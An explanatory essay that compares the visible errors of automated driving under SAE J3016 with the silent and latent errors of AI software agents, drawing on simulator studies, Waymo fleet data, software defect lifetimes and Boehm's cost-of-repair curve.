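# Silent and delayed errors in software agent work, compared with the visible errors of driving

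## What the driving standard assumes about human supervisors

When people hand work to a machine, someone usually still supervises it, and that person can correct only the mistakes they find out about. If an automated car drifts over a line, brakes for no reason or pulls to one side, the person in the driver's seat can usually see or feel it within seconds. The supervisor of an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, for instance to edit code, change records or send messages) gets no such immediate sign. The agent may enter a wrong figure in a ledger or leave a fault in a program, and weeks can pass before anyone checks the line that contains the error.

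The best-known description of how a person and an automated system share a job is J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE is an association of engineers in the automotive, aerospace and commercial-vehicle industries. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels according to which parts of driving the system does and which the human does. Writers of autonomy scales for AI agents have borrowed the scheme, so it matters what feedback SAE's engineers assumed the human would have.

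### The six levels

SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014. It began as a common technical vocabulary and gradually came to cover human roles, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a ten-year retrospective. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), introduced plainer one-line descriptors of the levels, with a warning that these are not the definitions. The definitions and examples below come from the April 2021 edition, which ISO, the international standards body, also published under its own number.

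SAE divides the "dynamic driving task" between person and machine. This task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what turns up, planning manoeuvres and signalling, all in real time, but not choosing the destination. SAE treats the "fallback" as a separate function, which begins when the system cannot carry on because something has failed or because the car is leaving the conditions for which the maker designed the feature, such as motorways in fair weather. Levels apply to individual features, so one car may have a Level 2 feature for the motorway and a Level 4 feature for parking.

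| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person does | Who handles the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives the rest and supervises | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives the rest and supervises | Driver |
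| 3, conditional driving automation | Performs the whole driving task under set conditions | Stays ready to take over | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high driving automation | Performs the whole driving task under set conditions | Rides as a passenger, or dispatches the car | System |
| 5, full driving automation | Performs the whole driving task wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Rides as a passenger, or dispatches the car | System |

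### Supervising, at Levels 1 and 2

"Supervise" is a technical term in J3016, and it applies only at Levels 1 and 2. A driver who supervises monitors the feature's performance, responds when the feature does something inappropriate, and completes whatever part of the driving task remains. Supervision is needed because a Level 2 feature can recognise and respond to only some of the events on a road. In one SAE example, a driver notices that adaptive cruise control is failing to keep its distance from the car ahead in a bend, and brakes. In another, a faulty brake caliper makes the car pull slightly to the left in stop-and-go traffic, and the driver sees the car leaving its lane and corrects it or switches the feature off. In both examples, the error affects how the car moves, so the driver can perceive it and correct it at once.

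SAE International defines monitoring as a "real-time" activity in which a person or a machine takes in and processes the data needed for driving. SAE accepts that drivers of ordinary cars look away to tune the radio or read signs, provided they check the road often enough to drive competently. But the definition excludes much of what people in offices call oversight. Someone who reads an agent's changes the next morning is reviewing them, which in SAE's terms is not monitoring and therefore not supervising. In a public chart, SAE International (2021) tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features".

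The chart's "must" is an instruction to drivers. The levels in J3016 itself only describe the role that a feature's design gives to the person, whether or not the person performs it. A driver who neglects to watch the road with cruise control engaged is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, for classification purposes, the fallback-ready user. The manufacturer assigns the level based on its design intent, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify the level. In 2026, SAE added that the document is not a safety standard. J3016 is therefore not evidence that people supervise well, which has to be tested in experiments on drivers. SAE's text suggests some doubt that they do, since it describes monitoring of the user as a countermeasure to over-reliance, mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3.

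### Being receptive, at Level 3

At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task and the person no longer has to supervise it. The person becomes a "fallback-ready user", someone qualified and able to drive who is "receptive" to a request to intervene and to an evident failure of the vehicle. SAE International compares this receptivity to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which a person can do without monitoring either one. A driver using cruise control, by contrast, must watch for trouble rather than wait for an alert.

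The system issues the request to intervene when it detects a failure in itself or approaches conditions it was not built for. If a radar sensor fails, for example, and the system can no longer reliably detect objects ahead, it issues the request, slows down, and keeps driving while the user gets ready. J3016 gives no exact figure for this interval, but it requires the system to be able to continue for "at least several seconds" after the request, and to make the request early enough for an appropriate response. If the user does nothing, the car may have a separate strategy for making a controlled stop in its lane.

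The system may not detect an evident failure, so the standard relies on the user to feel it. The standard example is a tyre blow-out in traffic. The car pulls hard to one side, and the user feels it, takes over and brings the car to the shoulder, whether or not the system has asked for help. SAE also gives the example of a broken suspension component and notes that the system may not be monitoring for that kind of fault, which is one reason a Level 3 car has to hand over control whenever the user asks.

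Popular summaries tend to omit the supervisor's duty to respond to an obvious malfunction, such as a burst tyre, even without an alert. The 2021 chart gives the Level 3 duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive", and *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, likewise says a driver must be available to take over upon request. The 2026 descriptor for Level 3 includes both triggers, saying human driving is needed after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". The omission matters when the levels are applied to software, because an agent can have a way to request help and still have no equivalent of the lurch a driver feels when a tyre bursts.

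SAE also gives a counterexample, in which a Level 3 car is moving along a free-flowing highway when the glass falls out of its left side mirror. The user does not notice, and SAE does not expect them to, because the failure is not apparent and does not impair the system's driving. This is sensible for the missing mirror glass, but some failures impair the driving without being apparent, and these correspond to an agent's hidden mistakes.

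Under J3016, the driver at Levels 1 and 2 must detect and respond to the automation's errors, including "undiagnosed" ones. From Level 3 upwards, the system monitors its own performance, and a Level 3 system must determine whether it has failed and, if so, issue a timely request for the user to intervene. If it misses its own error and the error produces nothing a person would feel, no human is responsible for catching it. This is tolerable on the road largely because a serious driving error seldom stays invisible for long, as the car ends up somewhere it should not be. A software agent's error may produce no comparable visible sign.

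The 2021 text allows a Level 3 vehicle to have a remote fallback-ready user, provided that the user can be receptive both to requests and to evident failures. This provision comes closer to the situation of someone overseeing an agent. The previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), had limited vehicles built for driverless operation to Levels 4 and 5 "after considerable debate" and deferred the question of remote users at Level 3. A person at a desk does not feel a tyre burst, so somebody has to build a channel that reports such failures, and until it exists the vehicle does not fit the definition. A person who oversees an agent is always remote in this sense, so it seems fair to apply the same condition to any agent that its makers describe as Level 3.

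### Stopping, at Levels 4 and 5

At Levels 4 and 5 the person in the car is a passenger, who need not supervise, answer requests or respond to failures, because the system performs its own fallback. When SAE returns to its example of the faulty brake caliper, the Level 4 system itself recognises the pull to the left, corrects for it, and continues at reduced capability until it reaches a "minimal risk condition".

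SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that a user or a system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash. The car might pull onto the shoulder or, in a worse case, stop in its path. A failing car is dangerous mostly because it is moving, so stopping removes most of the danger, though not all of it.

Stopping an agent prevents new mistakes but does not correct earlier ones. If an agent has spent the afternoon entering wrong exchange rates in a database, the wrong rates remain after it is halted, and other programs will keep reading them. Halting may be enough when the agent works on a draft that nobody else uses. Once its work has reached other people or programs, the closest equivalent of a minimal risk condition would have to include undoing, or at least quarantining, what the agent did before it stopped. That means knowing which actions were wrong,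 which the definition of a stopped car does not require.

### Silent errors and latent errors

The following terms describe mistakes that J3016 has no reason to cover. A *defect* is a fault in code, data or an analysis, whether or not it has had an effect. A *silent error* is already having an effect, but no usable signal of it reaches a person. A *latent error* has no effect until a later condition triggers it. *Discovery latency* is the time between when an error is made and when someone recognises it.

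An agent that maintains a billing program might change a line so that the program rounds the tax on each invoice the wrong way. This error is silent, because wrong invoices go out the same evening while the program reports success. The agent might also write a date routine that fails on 29 February. This error is latent, because the routine's output is correct until the next leap day. The error may then become loud, if the program crashes, or silent, if the program bills everyone for the wrong month without reporting an error.

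Silent and latent errors call for different checks. A silent error produces wrong outputs, so a person or a program can find it by comparing those outputs, such as invoices, with an independent calculation. A latent error hasn't affected the outputs yet, so someone has to read the code or run it under the condition that will trigger the error. The missing mirror glass in SAE's example is arguably a latent fault, because it makes no difference while the system drives but starts to matter when the user takes over and wants to change lanes.

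SAE's definition of the dynamic driving task excludes the choice of destination, so a car that drives faultlessly to the wrong address has made no error in that task. An agent can similarly misread a request and then do the wrong job without any step failing. A passenger will probably recognise the wrong street, but someone who receives a plausible analysis of the wrong question has to know enough to notice the mistake.

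### When notice comes in time

Anyone supervising a car or an agent works within a loop of five points: the error, its first effect, the moment someone notices, the diagnosis, and the repair. Discovery latency is the time from the error to the moment someone notices. It can include a latent stretch before the first effect and a silent stretch after it. If a reviewer catches the error before it has any effect, the silent stretch is zero.

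For supervision to work, notice and response must both come before the harm becomes costly to undo. Written out:

discovery latency + time to respond < time until the harm is costly to undo

On the road, all three quantities are small. To illustrate, a driver might have four seconds before a drifting car reaches the barrier, and need two to notice and one to steer. In agent work, the time before harm varies far more. A defect in a program that ships next month can go unnoticed for three weeks without doing damage. A payment to the wrong account may be hard to recover by the evening, and an email becomes impossible to recall almost at once. Supervision can therefore succeed even when notice comes late, and fail even when it comes quickly. Drivers have the advantage that errors become noticeable on about the same timescale as they cause harm, which can't be relied on in agent work unless someone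 arranges it.

The response to an error also differs. A driver with a burst tyre steers first and leaves the diagnosis to a mechanic. An agent's supervisor can sometimes also act before understanding the problem, by reverting the last change, but this gets harder with time. After three weeks, other people and other agents may have built on the faulty change, so that removing it breaks their work, and someone first has to work out what depends on what. A long discovery latency can therefore lengthen the response time, and both are on the same side of the inequality.

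### How many errors are standing at once

Discovery latency has a further consequence that is easy to miss when one thinks about errors singly. Undiscovered errors accumulate, and a result from queueing theory known as Little's law gives the number present at any time. In a steady state,

standing errors = rate at which errors arrive × average discovery latency

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. If an agent makes 40 changes a day to a code base and 2% are defective, it introduces 0.8 defects a day. If people take 21 days on average to discover each defect, the code contains about 17 undiscovered defects at any moment (0.8 × 21 = 16.8). If a car makes one driving error an hour and each takes two seconds (1/1,800 of an hour) to notice, the average number of unnoticed errors is about 0.0006.

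The agent in this example makes 0.8 errors a day, while the car makes 24 in a day of continuous driving. But the agent's errors last about 900,000 times as long, so it has some 30,000 times as many present at any given time. The driver's car rarely has an unnoticed error in progress, and when it does, it usually has only one. The agent's supervisor has no list of the 17 faults already in the code base when approving today's changes.

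The formula also shows which changes are worth making. Halving the defect rate to one per cent reduces the standing number to about 8. Finding defects after one day, at the original two per cent, reduces it to 0.8. If the agent doubles its output and nothing else changes, the number doubles to about 34, so defects in a faster agent's work must be found proportionally sooner to keep its supervisor in the same position.

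The count gives equal weight to a misspelt label and a corrupted ledger, so it measures exposure rather than damage. The 21-day average can also hide wide variation in how long defects go unnoticed. If half came to light after one day and half after 41, the total would still be 16.8 undiscovered defects, but the quickly found half would contribute only 0.4 and the slow half 16.4. Better checks for the kind of defect that people already find within a day would therefore hardly reduce the total. And if one defect in ten is never found, the total never levels off, because such defects accumulate at 0.08 a day, or about 29 a year.

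## Drivers whose automation fails without warning

Automated cars also make mistakes that they do not report. A lane-keeping system may follow an old road marking out of its lane, or a camera system may miss a pedestrian. The car issues no takeover request in either case, because its software has not detected a problem. Driving researchers call these "silent failures", meaning only that the car gives no alert. A silent failure is not necessarily a silent error, because the driver may still see the mistake, such as the car drifting towards the verge.

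At Level 2, the driver must catch such failures. The vehicle-safety researcher Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a normal drive can turn into a fatal crash within seconds, while people who have stopped paying attention can need tens of seconds to work out what is happening around them. If supervising drivers were usually this inattentive, supervision would often fail even on the road.

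### Four simulator experiments

Several groups have staged silent failures in driving simulators. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks), switched off the automation on a simulated motorway while some drivers were busy with a touchscreen game. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, varied how badly the steering went wrong. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, disabled the braking of an adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car ahead. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, built on the other three and tested whether displays on the windscreen help drivers catch hazards the car has missed.

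| Experiment | Drivers | What went wrong | Second task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louw and colleagues | 30, with 12 failures each | Steering and speed control switched off at 70 mph | Finding arrows on a touchscreen, in half the drives | Drivers took over after all 360 failures; 50 lane excursions in 356 usable cases |
| Mole and colleagues | 20, with 192 short trials each | Steering drifted off course in a bend at 18 mph | Listening for target letters, in half the trials | Car left the road in 9 trials (0.25%) |
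| Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues | 49, with 2 failures each | Cruise control did not brake for a braking van at 100 km/h | None | Later braking than with ordinary cruise control; 9 drivers noticed no failure |
| Wang and colleagues | 48, with 6 failures each | Car did not respond to a hazard on city streets | None | No takeover in 32 of 218 analysed events |

### How soon drivers noticed

The motorway failures were designed to be hard to notice: the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, a symbol on the dashboard changed, and no alarm sounded. Drivers still took back control every time, on average within about two seconds. They were quicker on curves (1.5 seconds) than on straights (2.4 seconds), probably because a car that stops following a bend is visibly pointing the wrong way. Even so, 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened on curves, where the car needs more correction and drivers may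 have less time to make it.

Mole and colleagues measured this relationship directly. They described each failure by the time the car would take to reach the edge of the road if nobody steered, which ranged from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds, and then measured how much of that time was left when the driver took over. For drivers without a second task, the average was roughly:

time left at takeover = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time available at the failure

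When a failure gives the driver 2 seconds before harm, about 1.05 seconds remain at takeover, so the driver has reacted after about 0.95 seconds. When a gentler drift gives 7 seconds, about 2.85 remain, so the driver has reacted after about 4.15. Drivers took more than four times as long to respond to the gentler drift but still had a larger safety margin, because the time before harm increased by more seconds than the discovery latency did. With the gentlest drifts, some 15-second trials ended before the driver had taken over.

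Expecting the automation to work slows people down even when the trouble is in plain view. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had each driver follow a van twice, first with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic, and then with the adaptive kind. When the adaptive system failed to respond to the braking van, drivers braked significantly later than they had with the ordinary system, and they were slower at the first failure than at the second. Nobody had told them that it would fail. The researchers modelled the decision to brake as a build-up of evidence, A:

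rate of change of A = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + noise

Looming is the rate at which the image of the van expands, relative to its size. The driver brakes when A reaches a threshold of 1. The constant k sets how strongly surprise counts, and m is all other evidence for or against braking. In one version of the model, a driver who expects the cruise control to brake already expects some looming, so the surprise builds up more slowly. In the other, the driver is less alert, which lowers k. The second version fitted the spread of braking times better, but it needed an extra parameter and predicted a pattern across braking strengths that the data did not clearly show. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

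When drivers were asked afterwards what had first alerted them to a failure, 27 said the system had not handled the situation as they expected, and 12 said the van had come too close. Nine had not noticed a failure. The analysis covers braking times from all 49 drivers, so these nine presumably braked for the van but thought it was ordinary traffic, correcting the driving error without discovering the fault that caused it.

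Drivers did worst in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where the car held a normal course and failed to react to something outside the car, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. In such a case, the car's movement doesn't change until it is nearly too late. All the events were heading for a collision, and drivers did not intervene in about 15% of them. When they did intervene, they had on average 1.1 seconds left. They had about a second more when the hazard was in open view than when it was hidden, and about 0.6 seconds less at night.

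The displays were meant to make the car's mistakes visible. One drew boxes around every object the car had detected, so a missed pedestrian had no box. Another drew the car's planned path, which in a failure might run straight through the hazard, and a third combined the two. All three are examples of *substitute feedback*, any check that reveals a system's errors when the work itself does not reveal them in time. Drivers who saw the boxes reported better awareness of the situation than drivers with no display, while those who saw the planned path mainly reported more trust in the car. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A further analysis found an indirect benefit, in which the displays raised awareness and greater awareness was associated with successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew the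 outcome, and each combination of display and lighting had only six drivers. The experiment therefore gives weak support for the displays, and some of them may increase trust in the car when drivers should trust it less.

### The effect of a second task

Drivers handle automation failures considerably worse when they are looking away from the road. In the motorway experiment, 35 of the 50 lane excursions happened while drivers were also playing the touchscreen game, and 15 while they were only watching the road and reading signs. Average takeover times were 1.49 seconds in one condition and 2.18 in the other. The paper's text gives the shorter time for the drives with the game, but Louw and colleagues conclude that the game slowed drivers, so the two figures are apparently swapped. In the ten seconds before a failure, half of the players' fixations were on the centre console, where the game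 was, and about a third were on the road.

A task that involved only listening and thinking did less harm. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers listening for target letters took over with about 0.1 seconds less to spare, and their first steering correction was about 12% smaller. These small differences matter when time is short. For a failure that leaves the driver 2 seconds, the researchers' model predicts that the car would leave its lane 1.3% of the time with an undistracted driver and 4.4% with a distracted one.

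These results probably overstate how well drivers cope, because participants in both steering experiments knew that failures were coming and met them repeatedly. Mole and colleagues treat their predictions as a best case. They calculate that if surprise delayed drivers by one more second, more than 75% of failures on two typical bends would end outside the lane. Looking at the road is not always enough either. Louw and colleagues cite a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues in which over a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag although their eyes were on it. They also describe a crash in March 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software had classified her as a false positive, and the safety driver, who could have seen the error through the windscreen, was watching a show on a phone.

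### Why driving errors surface within seconds

The drivers in these experiments had two advantages that have nothing to do with skill. They could see the car's position continuously, and a steering error makes that position worse with every moment. If a car stops turning in a bend and carries on straight ahead, its distance from the proper path grows with the square of the time. It reaches the edge of the lane after roughly:

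time = √(2 × radius of the bend × distance to the lane edge) ÷ speed

Mole and colleagues give two examples of how long a car takes to leave its lane when the automation stops steering in a bend. In both, the car starts in the middle of a lane 3.65 metres wide. It takes 1.6 seconds at 60 mph on a rural road with a bend of 500 metres' radius, and 2.7 seconds at 70 mph on a motorway with a radius of 2,000 metres. A smaller steering error takes longer, but the car moves further off course for as long as the error persists, so even a faint error becomes obvious.

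If the driver still does nothing, the car hits a kerb, a barrier or another vehicle. The worst errors have a short discovery latency because the people involved know at once that something has gone wrong, even if investigators need months to establish the cause.

### What a near miss leaves behind

Many driving errors have no physical consequence. The simulator recorded all 50 lane excursions, but on a real motorway with an empty lane alongside, the driver would have steered back and driven on, and there would be no crash report. Koopman imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs and drives through the thousandth. If no one is crossing at that moment, nothing happens, and a supervisor who has long since stopped watching for stop signs may not notice the mistake.

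A near miss is thus visible only briefly. The car may have stored its sensor data, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a near miss and search the recordings for it. Finding near misses matters because the faults that caused them are still there after the driver has intervened. The next time the same fault affects the car, a pedestrian may be on the crossing.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

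Automated cars of the same design run much the same software, so they share its weaknesses, whereas one person's misreading of a road closure is little evidence of how other drivers will do. A weakness in the shared software is a latent error, and if the situation that triggers it is rare, the fleet can drive for a long time before anyone learns of it. For example, if a fault occurs once in 5 million miles on average, a test of 1 million miles has an 82% chance of missing it.

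Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had this kind of trouble in 2026. Its cars carry passengers without a human driver, so nobody on board has the job of supervising. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones. The department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Potter also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to get past a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic. The company then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them, its second such halt of the year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists those markets as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles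 County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Anyone standing nearby could see each of these incidents. But no one could tell from a single incident whether the car had met an unusual arrangement of cones or whether every Waymo car was liable to do the same. The regulator acted against the whole fleet only after a series of them. The company had already recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). A recall of that size addresses a design fault, which inspecting one car's daily driving is unlikely to reveal.

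### How many miles a crash rate takes

Less than two months before the ban, Waymo reported that its cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver and had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). The company put the reduction at 82%, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 1,026 expected injury crashes and about 185 actual ones, or one actual injury crash for every 1.5 million miles.

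The good record and the ban are compatible. An average over 271 million miles can be excellent even if the cars handle one unusual situation badly, because that situation accounts for few of the miles. A car that enters a construction zone without hitting anything also doesn't add to the crash count.

No individual could have learned the average by watching, because someone who rode 12,000 miles a year in such a car would expect one injury crash in about 120 years. Even a fleet has to drive very far to measure how often the rarest outcomes happen. If crashes of some kind happen independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash,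 which is more than the total distance in Waymo's analysis.

Outside researchers have less data to work with. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports on an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. That amounts to about 64 Waymo crashes, a number that chance alone could easily shift by a quarter in either direction. The difference from human drivers is far too large for chance to explain, but its exact size is uncertain. Crash data for automated cars are also much harder to sort through than those for human drivers, as Hughes (2026) observes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. The results describe the software that drove those miles, and each substantial update makes them a less certain guide to the cars now on the road.

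The illustrative figure of 0.0006 unnoticed errors at any moment therefore applies to individual driving errors, such as a drift or a missed braking point. It leaves out design faults, which can remain in thousands of cars for months even if people notice every resulting swerve within two seconds. A driver can see that the car is leaving its lane, but cannot learn from any number of ordinary trips whether it does so once in a million miles or once in ten million, or how it will behave at a kind of road closure it has not encountered.

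## How long software defects stay hidden, and whether late repair costs more

Ordinary programs also contain faults that nobody can discover just by using them. Version control systems such as Git store every change to a program (a "commit") with its date, so once someone fixes a defect, researchers can search the history for the commit that introduced it and count the days between the two. The results mostly describe code that people wrote before AI agents existed. They give a baseline for how long errors go undiscovered in work where mistakes are not visible the way a car leaving its lane is.

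### Tracing a fix back to its cause

The most direct way to measure how long bugs stay hidden is to use developers' own notes. A developer who fixes a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, can add a line starting with "Fixes:" that names the commit that introduced it. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) collected 125,183 pairs of faulty commits and their fixes from twenty years of kernel history.

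When there is no record of which commit introduced a defect, researchers often use an algorithm called SZZ, which finds the earlier commits that touched the lines a fix changed. SZZ works poorly when the fix only adds a missing check, because there is no old line to trace. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) applied SZZ to 549 Android vulnerabilities (defects that an attacker can exploit). Their mean lifetime ranged from 883 to 1,350 days, depending on which earlier commit was counted as the cause. Often no single commit is the cause. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that it takes at least four commits, on average, to introduce a vulnerability.

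Bug reports and version numbers give a rougher estimate. In *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs*, Chen, Nagappan and colleagues (2014) dated each bug from the earliest version that its report listed as affected. The code-hosting company GitHub used a similar method in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) and estimated about four years to detection, but warned that the method "likely skews long". Developers often apply a fix to every version up to a certain number, even if the flaw first appeared long after the oldest of them.

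Most of these studies measure the time until a fix, which is longer than discovery latency because it includes the repair. The difference is usually small. In the projects that Chen and colleagues studied, the median time from report to fix was about a week. Repair can take longer for vulnerabilities. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of Python packages in which developers fixed 41% of vulnerabilities only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) points out that users also stay exposed until they install the fix, so the time a flaw spends in the source code can understate the danger.

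### Medians and long tails

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), the largest vulnerability study cited here, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues estimated average vulnerability lifetimes in 11 open-source projects. They first checked their method on 1,171 vulnerabilities for which people had already identified the commits at fault.

| Study | Defects | Time hidden | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
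| Qu | 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel | Median 0.7 years, mean 2.1 | 13.5% lasted over 5 years and 4.2% over 10; the longest lasted 20.7 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects | Mean about 4 years | About 2 years in Chromium (the basis of the Chrome browser), 7 in OpenSSL (an encryption library) |
| *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* | 549 vulnerabilities in Android | Mean 2.4 or 3.7 years | Standard deviation of 2.2 or 2.7 years |
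| Chen and colleagues | 17,187 bugs in 20 Apache projects | In a typical version, 33% of new bugs went unreported until after the next version | In a typical version, 18.9% of reported bugs came from earlier versions |

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which a flaw's age has no effect on its chance of discovery. With a mean of four years:

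share still hidden after t years = e^(−t ÷ 4)

Half of the flaws would then last more than 2.8 years, and a tenth would last more than 9.2 years. A flaw that had already survived five years would survive another four years on average.

The time that kernel bugs stay hidden is more unevenly spread. People find many of them quickly, but some last a very long time. An exponential distribution with the same mean of 2.1 years would have a median of 1.5 years and leave less than 1% of bugs hidden after ten years. The actual median is half as long, and the actual share is about five times as large.

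Many of these long-lived bugs are latent errors that need a rare trigger. Race conditions, in which two operations interfere only if their timing is unlucky, took an average of 5.1 years to find. Qu's main example entered the kernel's networking code in August 2006, when a developer fixed a different bug. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using a record, and in one rare case the new code raised the count twice but lowered it only once, so the record stayed in memory permanently. Another developer fixed the bug in August 2025 and had to run a test script in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce it.

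The number of users also affects how long a defect stays hidden. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) notes that far fewer people run a kernel before its release than after, and more users are likely to report more faults. A script that an agent writes for three people in an accounts department has far fewer users than Linux, so a fault that appears only in rare cases may stay hidden much longer.

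### What the records leave out

These studies measure each defect's lifetime up to its fix, so they leave out defects that nobody has found yet. This makes recent code look better than it is. In Qu's data, bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and those introduced in 2022 only 0.8, but by January 2026 a bug from 2022 could have lasted at most about four years.

Qu therefore prefers to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022, and describes this as real progress. Some of it probably is, since kernel developers now have much better automatic testing. But it is hard to believe that nobody fixed a kernel bug from 2010 within a year. More likely, few developers wrote "Fixes:" lines at the time, so the early repairs don't appear in the data. A reader commenting on LWN (2025), a Linux news site,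 says that the networking developers began to insist on these lines before others did, and that many teams now fold an early fix into the original commit, which removes the bug from the record. Only about 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix have a "Fixes:" line.

The records thus omit some of the shortest lifetimes as well as the longest, and nobody knows which omission affects the average more. The average also depends on when the bugs were fixed. When Qu counted only fixes from 2025, the mean lifetime was 2.8 years rather than 2.1, because developers were clearing a backlog of old networking bugs. A rise in the average age of newly fixed bugs can therefore mean that people are finding more of the old ones.

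Chen and colleagues also looked at individual files. In a typical version, 29.4% of the files with no bug reported yet contained one that someone reported later.

### Boehm's curve and the IBM figures

Many software engineers believe that the cost of fixing a defect rises steeply the longer it stays hidden. The idea goes back to Barry Boehm of the defence contractor TRW, who published it in 1976 and developed it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm combined data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs into a curve showing the relative cost of fixing an error in each phase of a project. On large projects the cost grew about a hundredfold from the first phase to the last, and on small ones it grew more slowly.

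The usual explanation for why late repair would cost more is that early mistakes spread. If one sentence in a specification is wrong, programmers may write hundreds of lines of code to match it, and others may write tests and manuals for that code. According to O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?*, Kent Beck, who pioneered Extreme Programming, argued that a steep rise in repair costs over a project would make the method impossible because it relies on putting off decisions.

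Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for evidence that defects cost more to fix the later they are repaired. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related works. They found nine sources with data from real projects, most of them old, and generally could no longer obtain the underlying numbers. One paper about NASA projects listed nine "studies" of the effect, of which only Boehm's used real project data and four were fictitious examples. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about weak evidence in software engineering, argues that Boehm's few sources were misrepresented and that one of them found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

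An even better-known set of figures has a weaker source. Roger Pressman's 1982 textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach* puts the cost of correcting an error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 67 after release. Later editions changed the last figure to "between 60 and 100". Writers commonly attribute these numbers to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but Pressman cited only course notes from 1981. Bossavit searched for the institute and concluded in *Rubric* that it was an internal training programme that had dropped the name before 1982. If project data ever existed, they date from 1981 at the latest and possibly from the 1960s.

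The attribution grew more impressive as people copied it. In a second note, also titled *Rubric*, Bossavit traces a sentence from a 2006 web article that credits IBM but contradicts the chart printed beside it. A search for its wording found about 130 copies on the web and nine in scholarly articles. *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty*, which Bossavit wrote as Morendil (2016), describes a 2014 conference paper that credits the finding to "researchers at the IBM Systems Science Institute" in 2009, decades after that name had disappeared. The ratios may still be right, but nobody can check them.

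### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and design tools. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their work and record where each defect arose and where they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it turned up. The result therefore covers finding a defect, fixing it and checking the fix. These are some of the median times, in minutes:

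| Where the error arose | Found in the first review | Found when testing single parts | Found when testing parts together | Found when testing the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

A coding error found in the system test took three minutes longer to resolve than one found in the first review. Errors made during planning took 8 minutes to resolve when found in a requirements review and 24 when found in unit testing. This threefold increase was the only one in the data that was statistically distinguishable from the rest, and it is far smaller than Boehm's curve would suggest.

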